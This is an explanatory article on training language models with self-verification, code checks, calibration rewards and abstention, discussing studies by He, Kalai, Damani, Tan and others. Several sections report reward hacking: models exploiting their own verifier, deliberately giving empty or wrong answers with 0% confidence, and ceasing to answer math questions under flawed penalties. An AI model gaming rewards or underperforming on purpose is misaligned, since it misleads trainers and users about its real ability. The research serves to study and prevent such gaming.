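In the largest test of cognitive dissonance, a replication by Vaidis and colleagues, being free to refuse made no difference to students' attitudes. GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the participants in classic accounts of dissonance than like these students. One possible reason is that its training text contains many such accounts, along with many stories of people who talk themselves into what they have chosen. A model could reproduce that pattern without having any internal conflict to reduce.

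GPT-4o's new ratings moved towards agreement with the essay in both groups of conversations, and they were not corrections in any useful sense. An opinion of Putin can't be checked against a correct answer, but the two groups' ratings moved in opposite directions from the same starting point, so at most one group's can have become more accurate.

Tsui retrained a model to see whether its handling of errors would change. The studies of GPT-4o and of the health claims involved no retraining, so their results could reflect a learned preference for consistency, imitation of human writing, or training to please users. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by running the same prompts on versions of one model saved before and after each training stage, preferably on questions with a known answer.

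## Adding an outside check: verification, calibration and abstention

A model can't approve its own mistakes if something else decides whether its answers are right. For some problems, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Making 30 out of the numbers 2, 5, 7 and 10 takes some searching, but confirming that 5 × 7 − 10/2 equals 30 takes seconds. Researchers have tried to use this difference in training, with checks that range from the model's own judgment of its answer to a full answer key.

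### Letting the model mark its own work

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, Bingxiang He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles of this kind, called Countdown, and tested them on another 1,000. After the model wrote a solution, it received a separate prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward. Both models were more accurate on the test problems than models rewarded for average log-probability, a confidence reward that had led to collapse on DAPO.

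He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the verdict still comes from the model, so it isn't strictly an outside check. It can do better than a vote because judging a solution is a different and easier task than producing one. A model that can't find the right expression may still be able to calculate the value of one it is given.

Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which the researchers interpret as the model trying to exploit its own verifier. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, but that is weak evidence that the verdicts separated good solutions from bad ones. A model that solves 70% of the puzzles could approve every solution and be right 70% of the time. The share of correct solutions also kept rising, which is better evidence, because if the model had approved everything, all its solutions would have earned the same reward and it would have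 learned nothing from them.

The smaller base model learned with only one of two verification prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and improved from just above 60% to over 80%. Countdown is nearly ideal for this method because checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic. Checking where an obscure band was formed takes the same knowledge as answering the question, so a second look helps much less.

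### A program with extra votes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks solutions partly by running code. For each solution, a verifier model writes a Python program based on the question and the solution, and an interpreter runs it. If the output matches the solution's answer, the solution gets ω votes instead of one. Training then continues as in ordinary majority voting, using the answer with the most weighted votes as the label.

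Suppose a model gives the wrong answer A six times and the correct answer B four times. If one B solution passes the check and no A solution does, B has 3 + ω votes against A's six, so B wins whenever ω is greater than 3. With ω = 5, B wins by eight votes to six. But if one A solution passes too, A wins by ten votes to eight.

The interpreter does the arithmetic correctly, but it runs whatever program it receives. If a solution leaves out a train's return journey and the verifier copies that mistake into its code, the program will confirm the wrong answer. The check should catch calculation errors more reliably than misreadings of the question. If no solution passes, the answer is still chosen by ordinary majority vote.

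*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) describes SCoRe, an older method that uses gold labels to train a model to correct its own answers. Without such training, models often became less accurate when they reviewed their answers. SCoRe checks the revised answer against a gold label, so the model loses reward if it leaves an error in place or abandons a correct answer.

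### When the answer key rewards guessing

Grading against a perfect answer key can still teach a model to confabulate. Usually, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance beats abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

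The same happens in training. Suppose a model responds to a question ten times. It abstains five times and guesses five times, and one guess is right. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so under GRPO the right guess has an advantage of +3 and each of the other nine responses has −0.33. Training discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a wrong guess. The guesses have a total advantage of +1.67 and the abstentions −1.67, so the model learns to guess more often.

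Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement shows how uncertain the model was, but accuracy-based grading would not have rewarded it for expressing that uncertainty.

Birthdays are hard for any language model because they follow no pattern it could use to infer a missing one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a model will give false answers for at least 20% of them just after pretraining. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests reward it for guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing false claims. Adding a search engine doesn't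 remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded when the search fails. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same case in a peer-reviewed article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Their remedy in the 2025 paper is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering then earns on average

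p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a deduction of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% means 9 points. For 75%, the paper gives a deduction of 2, but its formula gives 3.

With a deduction of 1 point for a wrong answer, the 20% guess earns −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. In the group of ten responses, each abstention now has an advantage of +0.47, while the advantages of the five guesses add up to −2.34. The same training therefore pushes the model towards abstaining.

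OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But penalizing wrong answers prevents only errors the model has some reason to doubt. A model that is 95% sure of a popular misconception will still state it if the confidence threshold for answering is 90%.

### Paying for honest confidence

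A stated probability tells the user more than a choice between answering and abstaining. Suppose a model gives an answer and a confidence q, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common penalty is the squared error, (q − c)², known as the Brier score. If the answer's chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

This penalty encourages honesty because the model can remove the first term by stating its true chance of being right. The second term depends on the answer the model chooses. It is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The model may have no way to guarantee a right answer, but it can easily guarantee a wrong one by writing nonsense. If it then states a confidence of 0%, it avoids the penalty entirely.

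Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding 1 point for a correct answer. The average reward becomes

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

A model that has probability p of being right, and honestly states p as its confidence, now gets an expected reward of p². That is 0.36 when it has a 60% chance of being right and zero when it deliberately gives a wrong answer. The model can increase its reward both by stating its confidence more accurately and by finding better answers.

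The size and form of the penalty matter. The table gives the average reward for an honest model under four schemes. The last uses a logarithmic penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

| Chance of being right | Squared error alone | Correctness and squared error | Correctness and double squared error | Correctness and log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
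| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the double penalty, answering wrongly on purpose scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. With the log penalty, the threshold is about 65%.

When the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, a calibration reward can also teach it to doubt that answer, which a reward for correctness alone can't do. If the model sometimes states 90% confidence in the answer and sometimes 50%, the rewards are −0.81 and −0.25, so training lowers its confidence.

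### Calibration training in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on complete HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by stated confidence.

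| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness almost always stated a confidence above 90%, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the calibration reward lowered accuracy by less than one point and nearly eliminated calibration error. Calibration error fell similarly in an OLMo model, from 0.38 to 0.09, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3-8B.

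An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The researchers also added up the model's confidence in different answers to the same question, only one of which could be right. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets, so the model could still be highly confident in answers that contradicted each other.

Training a second model to judge the first one's answers gave much of the same benefit. This classifier had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets, though it was worse there at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also learned from gold labels, and using it means running two models.

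The researchers also tested the squared-error penalty alone, starting from the model they had trained for correctness. Accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its calibration error was a perfect 0.00. The researchers then applied the reward only to the text after the answer, where the model assesses its confidence, so that the reward could directly change this assessment but not the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the calibration error was 0.08.

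In another comparison, the researchers gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. Subtracting 0.5 and doubling gives 1, −1 and 0, so this scoring is equivalent to the 50% threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose. The calibration error was 0.31, not much better than when only correctness was rewarded. But to get confidence figures, the researchers told this model never to abstain during testing, so the result doesn't show how well it had learned when to abstain. They suggest that the reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above the threshold, and that a model that abstains on hard questions may stop attempting them.

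### Which rewards models learn to game

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a simple test for reward schemes that already make honest confidence the best policy. When the stated confidence is close to zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The squared-error penalty alone fails, because at 0% confidence a right answer loses 1 point and a wrong one loses nothing. Adding 1 point for correctness brings both to zero, so the scheme passes. If the penalty is then doubled, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0, so the scheme fails.

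They also show that calibration rewards and penalties for guessing are closely related. If a model faces the same question under every threshold t from 0% to 100%, stating 60% confidence is like answering whenever t is below 60% and abstaining otherwise. Averaging the points across thresholds with weight 2(1 − t), which counts low thresholds more heavily, gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

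Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with various rewards to see whether models would exploit the schemes that fail. The table shows its accuracy on easy problems from DeepMath, a difficult math dataset, and on HotpotQA, both intact and with sources removed.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with sources removed, easy | HotpotQA with sources removed, hard | Complete HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
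| Correctness | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Correctness and squared error | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and double squared error | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and log penalty | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double and log penalties, the model stopped answering DeepMath questions altogether but still answered the complete HotpotQA questions normally. When sources were missing, it lost a larger share of its accuracy on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Testing these rewards only on complete HotpotQA questions would have missed these problems.

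The theory doesn't predict every result. On the hardest problems in BigMath, another math set, the model trained only for correctness scored 32%, well below the 50% at which the double penalty should make deliberate errors worthwhile. Yet the double penalty hardly changed accuracy. Damani and colleagues likewise saw a log penalty destroy accuracy in a toy guessing task but not on HotpotQA, where their larger model scored 59.5%. Passing the test doesn't guarantee good training either. One scheme that passes, a hybrid of the squared and log penalties, reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%.

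Some of the apparent gaming may have been reasonable behaviour. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which counts as wrong in these experiments but may be the most useful reply when the relevant paragraphs are missing. But that can't explain why the log penalty cut accuracy by two-thirds even on the easy questions. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with full confidence or guess with almost no confidence.

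### The price of a label

In all these calibration experiments, the value of c came from gold labels, although the original hope was to do without an answer key. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues used 15,000 problems and kept only those with numerical answers, because errors by the automatic checker could make training unstable.

A calibration formula can't replace an outside check. Suppose a trainer used the model's majority answer as the label. Then p would be the chance of agreeing with the majority, and the reward p² would be highest when every sample agreed. The best policy would be to give the same answer every time with 100% confidence. The model would then be perfectly calibrated against its own votes, even if the answer was false.

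Existing text can provide a check without anyone labelling it. He et al. describe methods that reward a model for predicting how a passage continues. One of them, RLP, has the model write out its reasoning first and rewards it according to how much the reasoning improves the prediction. The passage doesn't depend on the model's predictions, though it may contain errors.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, go further and train a checker without gold labels. They show a language model a solution with a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each step, and use the probabilities the model assigns to the marks to locate the first mistake. Suppose the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 after the first step of a two-step solution and 0.2 after the second. A first mistake in the second step then scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.18 for no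 mistake and 0.1 for a mistake in the first step. They score many solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and train the checker to find the most plausible set of marks.

The score could become very high when every solution received the same label, regardless of where the mistakes were. Constant labels caused a similar problem in Wen and colleagues' search for coherent answers. The researchers had to add a correction. With it, the checker located first mistakes up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when judging each solution separately. When the checker chose among 256 solutions from a small Llama model, it did up to 6.9 points better than a majority vote.

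When used as a training reward, the checker was less prone to reward hacking than a checker trained on gold labels, though hacking still occurred. Gadetsky and colleagues report that it improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 4% more than rewarding correct final answers did. Models in that family can improve even with random rewards, so results from other families would be more convincing.

The checker began as a language model with 14 billion parameters, far larger than the Llama and Qwen models it checked. It was an outside source of judgement for those models and may have contained information they lacked. But its judgements came from its own training, and if it has learned the same error as the model it is checking, it will mark the faulty step as correct.
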